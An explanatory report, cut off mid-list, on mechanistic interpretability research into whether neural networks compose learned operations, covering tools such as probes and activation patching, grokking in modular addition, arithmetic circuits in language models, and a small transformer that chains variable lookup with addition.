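# How Neural Networks Combine the Operations They Have Learned: Evidence from Inside the Models

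## What counts as composing, and the tools for looking inside a network

A neural network composes when it produces an output by applying one learned operation to the result of another, or by joining parts that it learned separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside trained networks, investigate whether language models do this. They have to study the trained network because nobody writes its computations down. Developers choose a training procedure, which adjusts the network's weights (billions of numbers in a large model) until the outputs fit the training text, and those weights determine the steps from question to answer.

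The question "In what year was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?" can be answered in two steps: John Boyne wrote the book, and Boyne was born in 1971. The example comes from *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), which tests language models on many such two-step tasks. A model can write the intermediate answer, "John Boyne wrote it", where anyone can read it, before giving the year. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls this explicit reasoning. The harder case is implicit reasoning, where the model gives the year straight away and any step in between stays in its internal vectors.

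### Three routes to the same answer

The network might compose two steps, going from the title to Boyne and then from Boyne to 1971. The second step would use the same machinery that answers the plain question "When was John Boyne born?"

The network might instead rely on lookup, retrieving a stored output for a whole input without computing it from parts. A quiz page in the training text may pair the title with the year, and the network may have stored that pair. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case, a machine now known as Blockhead that seems intelligent only because it holds a gigantic table of inputs and outputs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that deflationary accounts treat language models as real-world approximations of Blockhead.

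Or it might use a heuristic, a partial rule that gives the right answer on some inputs without implementing the general operation. For example, it could infer from a recent English-language novel that the author was born between 1940 and 1985, then use a few more weak cues to narrow that to 1971. The birth-year example is hypothetical and may sound far-fetched, but *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case in arithmetic. One neuron in a language model responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons apply other crude rules that overlap on 158, so the model gets the right answer even though no single rule performs subtraction.

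A correct answer doesn't show which of these routes a model took, since all of them end in 1971. Even many correct answers don't help much if the questions are badly chosen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) discuss the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could produce the correct answer, the United States, because the actress and the country often appear in the same documents, or because "United States" is a good guess for almost any sentence ending in "the country of". Yang and colleagues judged 85% of the questions in an earlier test set to be open to such shortcuts. Lookup can also inflate scores. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), the better a model had memorized a well-known riddle, the more often it solved the original and the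 less often it solved an altered version for which the old answer was wrong.

A single network can also produce answers in several ways. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the same model can contain both sophisticated and crude mechanisms, and Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of both composition and direct retrieval in the models they examined. Asking whether a network composes is therefore usually too broad. It is better to ask whether it composes on a particular task, and sometimes on a particular input.

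### What each route predicts

The task can be written as y = g(f(x)), where x is the book title, f takes a book to its author, g takes a person to a birth year, and y is the answer. The value f(x), John Boyne in this example, is the intermediate variable. When the task chains two facts, researchers call this variable the bridge entity. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

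The formula describes the task, so any system that answers correctly satisfies it, including Blockhead. The dispute is over whether f(x) occurs inside the network on the way to y, and whether the part that computes g takes f(x) as input. The rival hypotheses make different predictions, including about held-out combinations, which are test items whose parts all occurred in training but never together. For the Boyne question, the training text would give the book's author and Boyne's birth year, but never the title together with the year.

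| | Composition | Lookup | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out combinations | Correct, if the network has learned both parts and can join them | Wrong, apart from lucky guesses | Correct where the rule happens to fit, wrong elsewhere |
| Intermediate variable (Boyne) | Present before the answer forms | Not needed | Not needed; the rule's own cues may be present instead |
| Replacing Boyne with Franz Kafka inside the network | Answer moves to 1883, Kafka's birth year | Answer stays at 1971 or breaks down | No reliable move to 1883 |
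| Parts shared across tasks | The part that finds birth years also serves other questions about birth years | Only general parts for handling text | Shared with any task that offers the same cues |

None of these rows is decisive alone. Success on held-out combinations rules out plain lookup, but a model could still succeed through what Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) call pattern matching in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Boyne also wrote *The Heart's Invisible Furies*. Suppose that in the training text the author's nationality is the same for both titles, and so is the author's birthplace. A learner could conclude that the titles are interchangeable and use the birth year it has seen for one to answer for the other, without working out who wrote either book. Pattern matching works only on inputs that such substitutions connect to the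 training data, a set Chang and colleagues call the coverage. In small networks that they trained on made-up tasks, accuracy on unseen combinations rose with the number of shared contexts that supported a substitution.

The same networks grouped interchangeable fragments into tight clusters of internal vectors, one for each value of f(x). Such a cluster looks much like an intermediate variable, so the distinction in the table between composing and very thorough pattern matching may not be sharp.

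The presence of the intermediate variable is also imperfect evidence of composing, because the network may not use it. The title of a famous book may call up its author's name whatever the question was, so "Boyne" could be there as a by-product. Checking whether the variable forms before the answer helps a little. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traced a network through training and found that, while it was still memorizing, the final answer became probable before the bridge entity (the intermediate variable) had clearly formed, as expected from lookup. Replacing the variable is a stronger test, because a by-product can change without affecting the answer.

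The prediction about shared parts rests on the idea that a network breaks a task into subroutines and gives each its own module, which *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) calls structural compositionality. The alternative the paper considers is that the network matches new inputs to learned templates without dividing the task. If the modules exist, removing one should leave the others working. But a network could compose without separate modules, so failing this test is weaker evidence against composition than failing to respond when Kafka replaces Boyne.

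### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. No layer overwrites what it receives. It reads the vector at a position, computes something and adds the result:

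vector after the layer = vector before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only by adding to it and reading from it. The vector at layer 20 is the starting vector plus every contribution made since, so a researcher can examine or remove the contributions one at a time. After the last layer, a final readout converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the model assigns to that token coming next.

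An attention head moves information from some token positions to others. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies. To determine where to read, the head compares a "query" computed at the current position with "keys" computed at the available positions, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. To determine what to copy, it applies a fixed linear transformation to the vectors it reads. In the Boyne question, a head at the last position might put most of its weight on the end of the book's title and copy whatever the stream there holds about the author. Another head could read from the same place and copy something else, such as the language of the title.

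An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position without using the vectors at other positions. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, usually into a much larger space, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons mentioned earlier. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

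A transformer that composes might therefore use MLPs at the title's position to retrieve "Boyne", an attention head to carry it to the last position, and later MLPs to retrieve "1971". Layers run in a fixed order, so the author has to be available before the layers that retrieve an author's birth year.

### Reading the vectors

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the network's final readout to a vector from a middle layer, as if the network had stopped there. If "Boyne" ranks near the top at layer 15 and "1971" takes over at layer 22, the sequence is consistent with composition. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because a middle layer may hold information in a form that the final readout does not decode well. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example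 from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the logit lens showed nothing interpretable before layer 21, but a version with a separately trained readout for each layer produced interpretable results earlier.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a network's internal vectors. A researcher could collect the vectors at the end of each of several thousand book titles, train a probe to predict the author's nationality, and test it on titles left out of the training. High accuracy would show that the vectors contain information about nationality.

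It would not show that the network uses that information. The logit lens and the probe both give correlational evidence. They show that some pattern in the vectors goes along with Boyne, but the network could ignore that pattern and retrieve 1971 by another route. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) make this point about probes in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method, likewise looks to causal approaches to find out which properties a model uses. A good reading from either tool is therefore a reason to run an intervention, which can test whether the network uses the pattern.

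### Changing the vectors

Ablation removes a part's contribution to see what fails without it. A researcher might set the output of one attention head to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and find that the network no longer answers questions about authors' birth years. Removing any part reduces the network's capacity somewhat, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares each ablation with the removal of a random set of parts of the same size and type. Replacing an output with zero, an average or a value from another input can also lead to different conclusions, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for such experiments, warns that this choice can even reverse the ranking of methods.

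An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces part of a network's internal state with the state from another input. For example, a researcher could run the network on a question about Kafka's *The Trial* and save the vector at the end of the title. The researcher would then run the network on the Boyne question, put the saved vector in the corresponding place, and let the later layers continue. If the network answers 1883, Kafka's birth year, this suggests that the vector encoded the author's identity.

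However, if the Kafka question also asked for a birth year, the saved vector might already have contained "1883", and the experiment would only have moved a finished answer from one run to another. To avoid this, the vector can be saved from a question with the same f and a different g, such as "In which city was the author of *The Trial* born?", whose answer is Prague. If the Boyne run now gives 1883, the year must have come from a step that took Kafka as its input. Khandelwal and Pavlick ran swaps of this kind between tasks such as translating a word's opposite into Spanish and translating it into German.

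Circuit discovery applies such interventions across a whole network to find a circuit, a small set of parts that is causally responsible for a behaviour. In the basic version, researchers patch each head and MLP in turn and keep those whose replacement changes the answer most. They then ablate everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. On the scale that Nikankin and colleagues use, faithfulness is 0 for a network with every part ablated and 1 for the intact network. Patching every part of a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part.

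Ablation, interchange interventions and circuit discovery by patching all give causal evidence, but of different kinds. Ablation tests necessity, meaning whether the behaviour suffers without the part. The faithfulness check tests sufficiency, meaning whether the circuit can produce the behaviour alone. Barez and colleagues add specificity, meaning whether an intervention affects the behaviour in question more than others. Specificity matters most for the prediction about shared parts. Two tasks may share a component because both need birth years, or because every task needs that component to read text, and only the first kind of sharing is evidence for composition.

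### The order of the tests

This report begins with memorization and rules of thumb, because if a network retrieved a stored answer, we don't need to explain how it combined the parts. It then turns to small transformers, where researchers can trace two operations from start to finish and learn what a composed computation looks like. This helps them search large language models for the intermediate answer and investigate why a network that has learned both facts sometimes fails to chain them.

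Chaining is only one form of composition. Another is binding, or keeping track of which things go together, as a network must do to represent who has what in "Ann has the key and Bob has the map." Researchers also test whether an operation still works when it is extracted as a vector and combined with others, and whether different tasks use the same circuits. Image generators face a related problem when a prompt combines concepts that never appeared together in training. All of this research relies on interventions, which can change an output for reasons other than the intended one. Researchers therefore need to check the intervention results before they can say whether the findings show the constituents that classical theories of mind require.

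## Telling a general algorithm from memorized answers and rules of thumb

Arithmetic suits this question because everyone agrees on what the general operation is, and researchers can produce as many unseen problems as they need. The clearest results concern modular addition, in which sums wrap around after a fixed number p. On a clock, p is 12, so five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. When p is 59, there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers to add, so a network could store every answer. Some networks learn to add instead, and researchers have worked out how they do it by examining their weights.

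### Addition as rotation

If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, with the number a at the angle 2πa/p, then adding b means turning by a further 2πb/p. Sums of p or more wrap around without a separate step, because a full turn leads back to the start.

A network works with coordinates, so it has to get from the coordinates of a and b to those of a + b. Two identities from school trigonometry do this. Write w for 2πk/p, where the frequency k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p go round the circle. Then:

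cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These two values act as an intermediate variable. They give the position of the sum on the circle, and they are the same for 17 + 19 as for 3 + 33. A third identity compares that position with a candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the network's weights can hold, so this step needs only multiplication by constants and addition. The network does it at several frequencies at once, and the score for c is the total over those frequencies:

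score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

When c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or p, so the cosine equals 1 at every frequency. If p is prime, a wrong c makes every cosine less than 1.

With p = 59, the correct answer to 17 + 19 is 36. At frequency 1, 36 scores 1 and 37 scores 0.994, so a little noise could make the network choose the wrong answer. With frequencies 1, 5 and 17 together, 36 scores 3 and 37 scores 0.994 + 0.862 − 0.237, or about 1.62. The extra frequencies help because numbers that are close together on one circle can be far apart on another. At frequency 17, 36 and 37 are 104 degrees apart. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 26 and 46, at about 1.79, still well below 3.

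### Reading the algorithm from the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They trained it on addition with p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and keeping the rest for testing. To look for circles, they applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, to the vectors that the network assigns to the numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them.

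The researchers then checked whether the neurons were computing the trigonometric identities. For the cosine at frequency 14, the neurons supplied about 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), which is very nearly 44 times the expression cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) in the first identity. In ablation tests, removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores significantly raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the discarded components had been acting as noise.

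Few interpretability results are this complete. The account covers the inputs, the intermediate variable and the readout, and the network does worse when researchers remove what it needs according to the account. But explaining this one operation in a one-layer network took a lot of manual work.

A working algorithm may also differ from the one researchers expect. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained two similar networks on addition modulo 59, and both placed the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention used rotation, a method the researchers call the Clock. The other, which had constant attention weights, used the Pizza method, which averages the two numbers' vectors and finds the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint.

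The Pizza can't determine the sum from a single circle when a and b lie opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre, where all the slices meet. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have this midpoint, though their sums differ. The Pizza's score is the Clock's score with each cosine multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. At frequency 1, the correct answer, 36, therefore scores 0.994 for 17 + 19 but only 0.027 for 3 + 33. Using several circles compensates for this, because a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't opposite on the others.

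The extra factor allowed Zhong and colleagues to tell the methods apart. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the output scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Changing a network's width or attention strength could abruptly switch it between methods. Finding numbers arranged in a circle is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm.

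### How a memorizing network comes to generalize

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied didn't use the rotation algorithm at first. It soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on the rest, and its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers use the term grokking for a jump to good performance on unseen items long after a network has fitted its training items. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

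The network began forming the rotation circuit well before its performance on unseen pairs jumped. Nanda and colleagues showed this by applying two measures to copies of the network saved during training. Restricted loss is the error that remains when only the five key frequencies contribute to the output. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when those five are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which means the rotation circuit was forming, but performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. It jumped only after that, while the network was losing its memorized answers. Anyone who tested the network only on unseen pairs at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had just memorized the training answers.

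Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. The measures can therefore explain a jump afterwards, but can't be used to predict when the next one will come.

Why would training replace a solution that already gets every training item right? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answer that memorizing takes larger weights. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

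total loss = prediction error + α × ½‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights, and α is the strength of the penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. A memorizing circuit has to change for nearly every new training example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A general circuit already handles the new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. Above some critical dataset size, the general circuit is more efficient, so weight decay favours it. If the network also learns the general circuit more slowly than it memorizes, grokking occurs.

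This account made predictions that nobody had tested. A network that has grokked should return to memorizing if training continues on fewer examples than the critical size. Varma and colleagues observed this and named it ungrokking. Near the critical size, both circuits should contribute to the network's output, and there they found networks that improved late but only partly, in one case to 83% accuracy on unseen items. Whether a network has the algorithm can therefore depend on how much data it was trained on and which data it was trained on last.

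*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) lists several studies that found grokking in other kinds of network, though some researchers had suspected it was peculiar to transformers. It also occurs in networks that learn to chain two facts. The order of memorizing and generalizing is less fixed than the early work suggested. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a small transformer on sequences from a set of random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. With few processes the network memorized them all, and with many it estimated the odds of the next symbol from the sequence it was given. In between, it generalized first and then gradually shifted to memorizing, the reverse of grokking. The lower boundary of this middle range depended on which circuit formed faster, so efficiency alone doesn't determine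 the outcome.

More training data doesn't always make networks generalize sooner. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, So, Lee and No (2026) trained transformers to fill in tables that score how well two strings match. The networks reached high accuracy on unseen strings fastest with a medium-sized training set, and larger sets slowed them down. When the researchers added four random bits to each target, networks with larger training sets fitted the whole rule-governed table before the four bits. Learning part of the rule seems to have helped them fit the training data, so memorizing and generalizing overlapped.

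### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and nobody knows exactly which sums they have seen. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that these models use what they call a bag of heuristics, rather than a robust algorithm or plain memorization. They studied four models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, on short prompts covering the four basic operations. They used interchange interventions to find a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96. In this circuit, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network build up the answer.

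About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues measured how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, then compared the responses with a list of simple patterns, such as "the first number is even" or "the result lies in a certain range". In Llama3-8B, 91% of the neurons matched at least one pattern. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. Removing neurons from all the patterns that applied to a given problem lowered accuracy much further. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

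Pythia's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, so the researchers could also check whether the heuristics had replaced another method. The heuristics had not, since they built up gradually and were already at work in the earliest copy that did arithmetic well.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to a different conclusion about almost the same models. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The models' vectors placed each number on four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix, because as the numbers increase, their positions go around the circles while moving steadily along the line. The sum 17 + 19 then splits into smaller problems, one for each circle, which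 show that the answer is even, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, ends in 6, and is at 36 on the circle of 100.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's vector with a nine-part helix for the correct number. This raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of parts. They found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The researchers suspect that layers 14 to 18 use trigonometric identities to combine the two helices, which is the central step of the Clock, but they could not isolate how this happens.

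In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied how a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does addition. They broke its activity into features, each of which responds to some recognizable content, and mapped which features influenced which. The company's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes two parallel paths for 36 + 59. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. The first gives roughly 92 and the second gives a final 5, so the answer must be 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The full report, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, warns that such maps show only part of what the model does.

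These three accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that responds when a sum ends in 6 a heuristic, Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as a wave with period 10, and in Anthropic's map it would be part of the last-digit path. The neuron described earlier, which responds to results between 150 and 180, helps estimate the answer's size. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports a similar division, in which slow waves approximate the size of the answer and fast waves determine properties such as whether it is odd or even.

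If GPT-J uses the Clock, it forms one representation of a + b that the later layers read, whereas a bag of heuristics needs no such representation. For small sums, the evidence favours a shared representation. At some layers, replacing the vector at the last position with only a helix for the sum worked better than replacing it with a summary that had three times as many parts. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) supports this by describing a module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds on several circles in parallel and is also used for questions about months. However, to change the model's answers, Goodfire's researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size.

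The evidence for a single algorithm is weak outside addition and subtraction. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix did worse than the statistical summary on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation. Both groups may be right about addition. If the missing step from a and b to a + b consists of many local rules, then GPT-J carries out the rotation with a bag of heuristics.

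### Exceptions stored inside a general mechanism

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) show that the same internal mechanisms can support both memorization and generalization. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers. For 5% of these, they replaced the true sum with a random number that differed from it in every digit, so the network could reproduce those answers only by memorizing them. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all the false sums and still added unseen numbers almost perfectly.

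The network learned to add before it memorized the false answers. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the true sum for almost every corrupted item, although it had never seen those sums in training. It began to produce the false answers only after step 5,000, and even then it still added. The researchers applied the logit lens to the first digit of the answer on corrupted items. At layer 2, the true digit ranked first about half the time and the memorized digit about 10% of the time. At layer 3, the figures were close to 0% and 100%.

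The change happened in neurons already used for addition. One false item was 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the true sum is 7564). An important neuron normally responds to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, among others. After the network memorized the false answer, the neuron's activity on this item fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its overall pattern stayed much the same. Du and colleagues call these local drops outlier heuristics. When they restored the neuron activity from before memorization, the network gave the false answers much less often but still added unseen numbers correctly.

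The network computes the sum from its parts and then overrides it, so lookup and composition are not cleanly separate here. The same happened in a second task that chained two facts. Erasing the bridge entity, which links the two facts, weakened the memorized answers too, though less than it weakened the genuine ones. The networks were small and few of the labels were false, so larger models may behave differently.

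Other networks separate the two functions more. In the transformer that Gibson and colleagues traced, the most developed memorizing and generalizing circuits both start by reading the previous symbol. In the second layer, the memorizing circuit identifies the process and retrieves its stored odds, while the generalizing circuit searches the sequence for earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

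Many real tasks require both learning a rule and memorizing facts. An English speaker, for example, forms "jumped" by rule but has to remember "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, work out mathematically when simple learners can learn a rule and memorize a set of arbitrary facts at the same time. Spare capacity makes this possible, but the penalty on large weights that works best for learning the rule can impair recall of the facts. In experiments with images, deeper networks considerably reduced this trade-off.

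### Signs of each route, and how they mislead

The best evidence that a network uses a general algorithm is an explanation of its weights that holds for every input. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports a full verification of this kind for a small transformer that adds multi-digit whole numbers. The studies of language models offer much less, since their explanations recover most of an effect on average, for numbers that fit into one token. Less complete evidence can mislead in either direction. A probe would find the true sum inside the networks that Du and colleagues trained, even when the network's output is false. Waves can also fit many patterns, so a good fit is weak evidence unless the same method fails where it should. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked this by fitting a helix to the numbers in shuffled order, and that helix had no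 causal effect.

Failure on new items suggests lookup, but a network shortly before grokking also fails on them. Disagreement between networks is another sign of lookup. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same images with the same random labels, changing only the starting weights. During training, the networks' predictions came to agree on the training images but became more confident and diverged further on new ones. Networks trained on the true labels gave largely the same predictions on new images. Agreement doesn't prove that networks share an algorithm, though, because they may all have learned the same shortcut, and Clock and Pizza networks give the same answers by different methods.

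Memorized items can also affect how easily others are learned. In the same experiments, each random label took fewer presentations to learn when the training set was larger. The number of presentations needed to reach 95% accuracy followed the formula a + b/n, where n is the number of training images and a and b are constants. Attri and Guth don't know why arbitrary pairs help one another, but a plain table of stored answers would not show this effect.

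Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama3-8B got wrong matched more heuristics on average than the ones it got right, although a model that relies on heuristics should make its errors where few of them apply. On the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. Uneven accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses heuristics either, because a single Pizza circle also does well on some pairs and badly on others. Nikankin and colleagues also compiled the list of heuristics themselves, and they acknowledge that they could find only patterns a person would recognize. A neuron that looks like a crude rule on its own may be one component of an exact method, and researchers can find out only by tracing what the later layers do with its output.

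## Tracing two operations joined in a small transformer

The modular-addition networks that Nanda and colleagues analyzed perform a single operation. Studying composition requires a network that performs two operations, passes the result of one to the other, and is small enough to trace from input to answer. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained such a network in *Assign and Add* by putting a variable lookup before the addition. Given c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, the network must compute b + 19 modulo 59. It looks up b to get the intermediate variable, 17, and then adds 19 to get the answer, 36.

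The network is a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each. Only the second layer has an MLP, because the researchers found that the task didn't need one in the first. The 12 variable names stand for different numbers from one problem to the next, so the network can't memorize a fixed value for any of them. Random padding between the assignments stops it from relying on fixed positions.

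Exoo and colleagues withheld two kinds of combination from training. They left out about 30% of the 3,481 pairs of numbers in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, 1 + c was also missing whenever c stood for 3. They also kept certain variables out of one side of the addition, so the network might see 14 + b but never b + 14. It later solved 99.4% of problems with withheld pairs and 99.6% of problems with variables in new positions.

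The network couldn't have achieved these scores by memorizing whole problems. But it could have scored just as well by learning addition separately for plain numbers and for variables, so the researchers had to look at its vectors to find out whether it had.

### From the variable to its number

The network receives the problem as a sequence of tokens: b, 17, some other assignments and padding, then +, b, 19, =. The plus sign comes before the two operands, and the network produces the answer at the equals sign.

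In layer 1, the head at each assigned number copies the variable's identity from the token just before the number. The vector at 17 now encodes both b and 17. At the equals sign, the same head copies b and 19 from the two operand positions into the vector there.

In layer 2, the head at the equals sign attends to the position whose tag matches the variable it has received. Exoo and colleagues calculated the matching score from the weights for every pair of variables, and it was highest when the two were the same. The head therefore reads from 17. The other operand is already a number, so the head reads 19 directly from that number's own position. This mechanism is a variant of an induction head, an arrangement of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what followed it.

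The head applies its fixed copying transformation, here written V, to both numbers and adds the results. The MLP then does the arithmetic, and its neurons respond in the waves familiar from networks that add by rotation. The last part of the computation is:

answer = readout(MLP(V(17) + V(19)))

Nothing in this expression depends on whether 17 arrived as a number or as b.

### One adder for numbers and variables

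If the expression is right, the MLP should receive nearly the same vector for 3 + 4 as for b + 4 when b is 3. Exoo and colleagues compared such vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity was high for problems with the same underlying addition and much lower for mismatched problems. The vector entering the MLP also pointed in almost the same direction as V of one number plus V of the other, while sums made from shuffled numbers did not match it.

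The researchers then ran the adder by itself. For each pair of numbers, they applied V, added the results and sent the sum straight through the MLP and the readout. The adder gave the right answer for all but two of the pairs (99.94%). Probes could predict the network's output from the vector after the MLP but not from the vector before it, so layer 2 isn't just copying an answer computed earlier.

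This is very good evidence that one part serves both kinds of problem. The evidence for the fetching step is a little weaker, because it comes from attention patterns and from reading the weights. The study reports no experiment that changed a vector halfway through a problem. The obvious one to add would be to swap the tags on 17 and 42. The network should then fetch 42 for b and answer 2 (42 + 19 is 61, or 2 modulo 59). Given how well the rest of the evidence fits, it would be surprising if it didn't.

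### How the two parts came together

The network learned to add plain numbers in its first 5,000 training steps, while it could still barely handle variables. Its accuracy on problems with variables jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400. The equals sign read only from operands that were already numbers just before the jump, but from both operand positions just after it. By then, the matching of variables to their tags had also become sharp.

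For about another 9,000 steps, the network still failed on problems that put b on the side of the addition where it had never appeared in training, because attention from the equals sign to b was too weak there. The network closed this gap between steps 14,500 and 16,000. For more than half of the training up to that point, it could already add and fetch numbers but couldn't combine the two operations for b in that position. A test that left out b would have missed this failure.

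Training connects the fetching step to the existing adder because doing so reduces the error. Suppose the problem is b + 19 and the correct answer is 36. The error falls if the head attends more to the position that holds 17, the number the adder must add to 19. The numbers change from problem to problem, but the right position always carries the tag of the variable in the question, so training strengthens the link between a variable and its tag. Exoo and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the network, this link dominates the first update to the layer-2 attention weights.

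The detailed analysis covers a single training run. A second run showed the same two jumps at different times, but the late difficulty involved a different variable, k.

### Applying a rule read from an example

The adder is stored in the network's weights, but people can also apply a rule they have only just seen. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) traces a small transformer that does something similar. It has an encoder, which reads the prompt, and a decoder, which writes the answer one token at a time while reading from the encoder's vectors. Each has two layers with eight attention heads per layer. The task follows a 2023 study by Lake and Marco Baroni, and that study's training method matters for the debate about classical theories of mind.

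Each prompt, or episode, has its own small language. For example, a prompt might give A = red, B = blue, D = pink and B S D = pink blue pink, and the model must then work out A S B. Here S outputs the colour of its second argument, then that of its first, then that of its second again, so A S B is blue red blue.

The researchers trained the network on 10,000 episodes and tested it on 2,000 others. Some of the symbol meanings or functions in a test episode might have come up in training, but never the whole combination. The network reached 94% accuracy. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, the preprint of this work, had reported 98%, and it laid out the computation in five attention steps. On the example above, they go like this:

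1. Each symbol in the statements reads from the same symbol in the question and copies its place there. The A in "A = red" picks up "1st" and the B in "B = blue" picks up "3rd", since S is 2nd.
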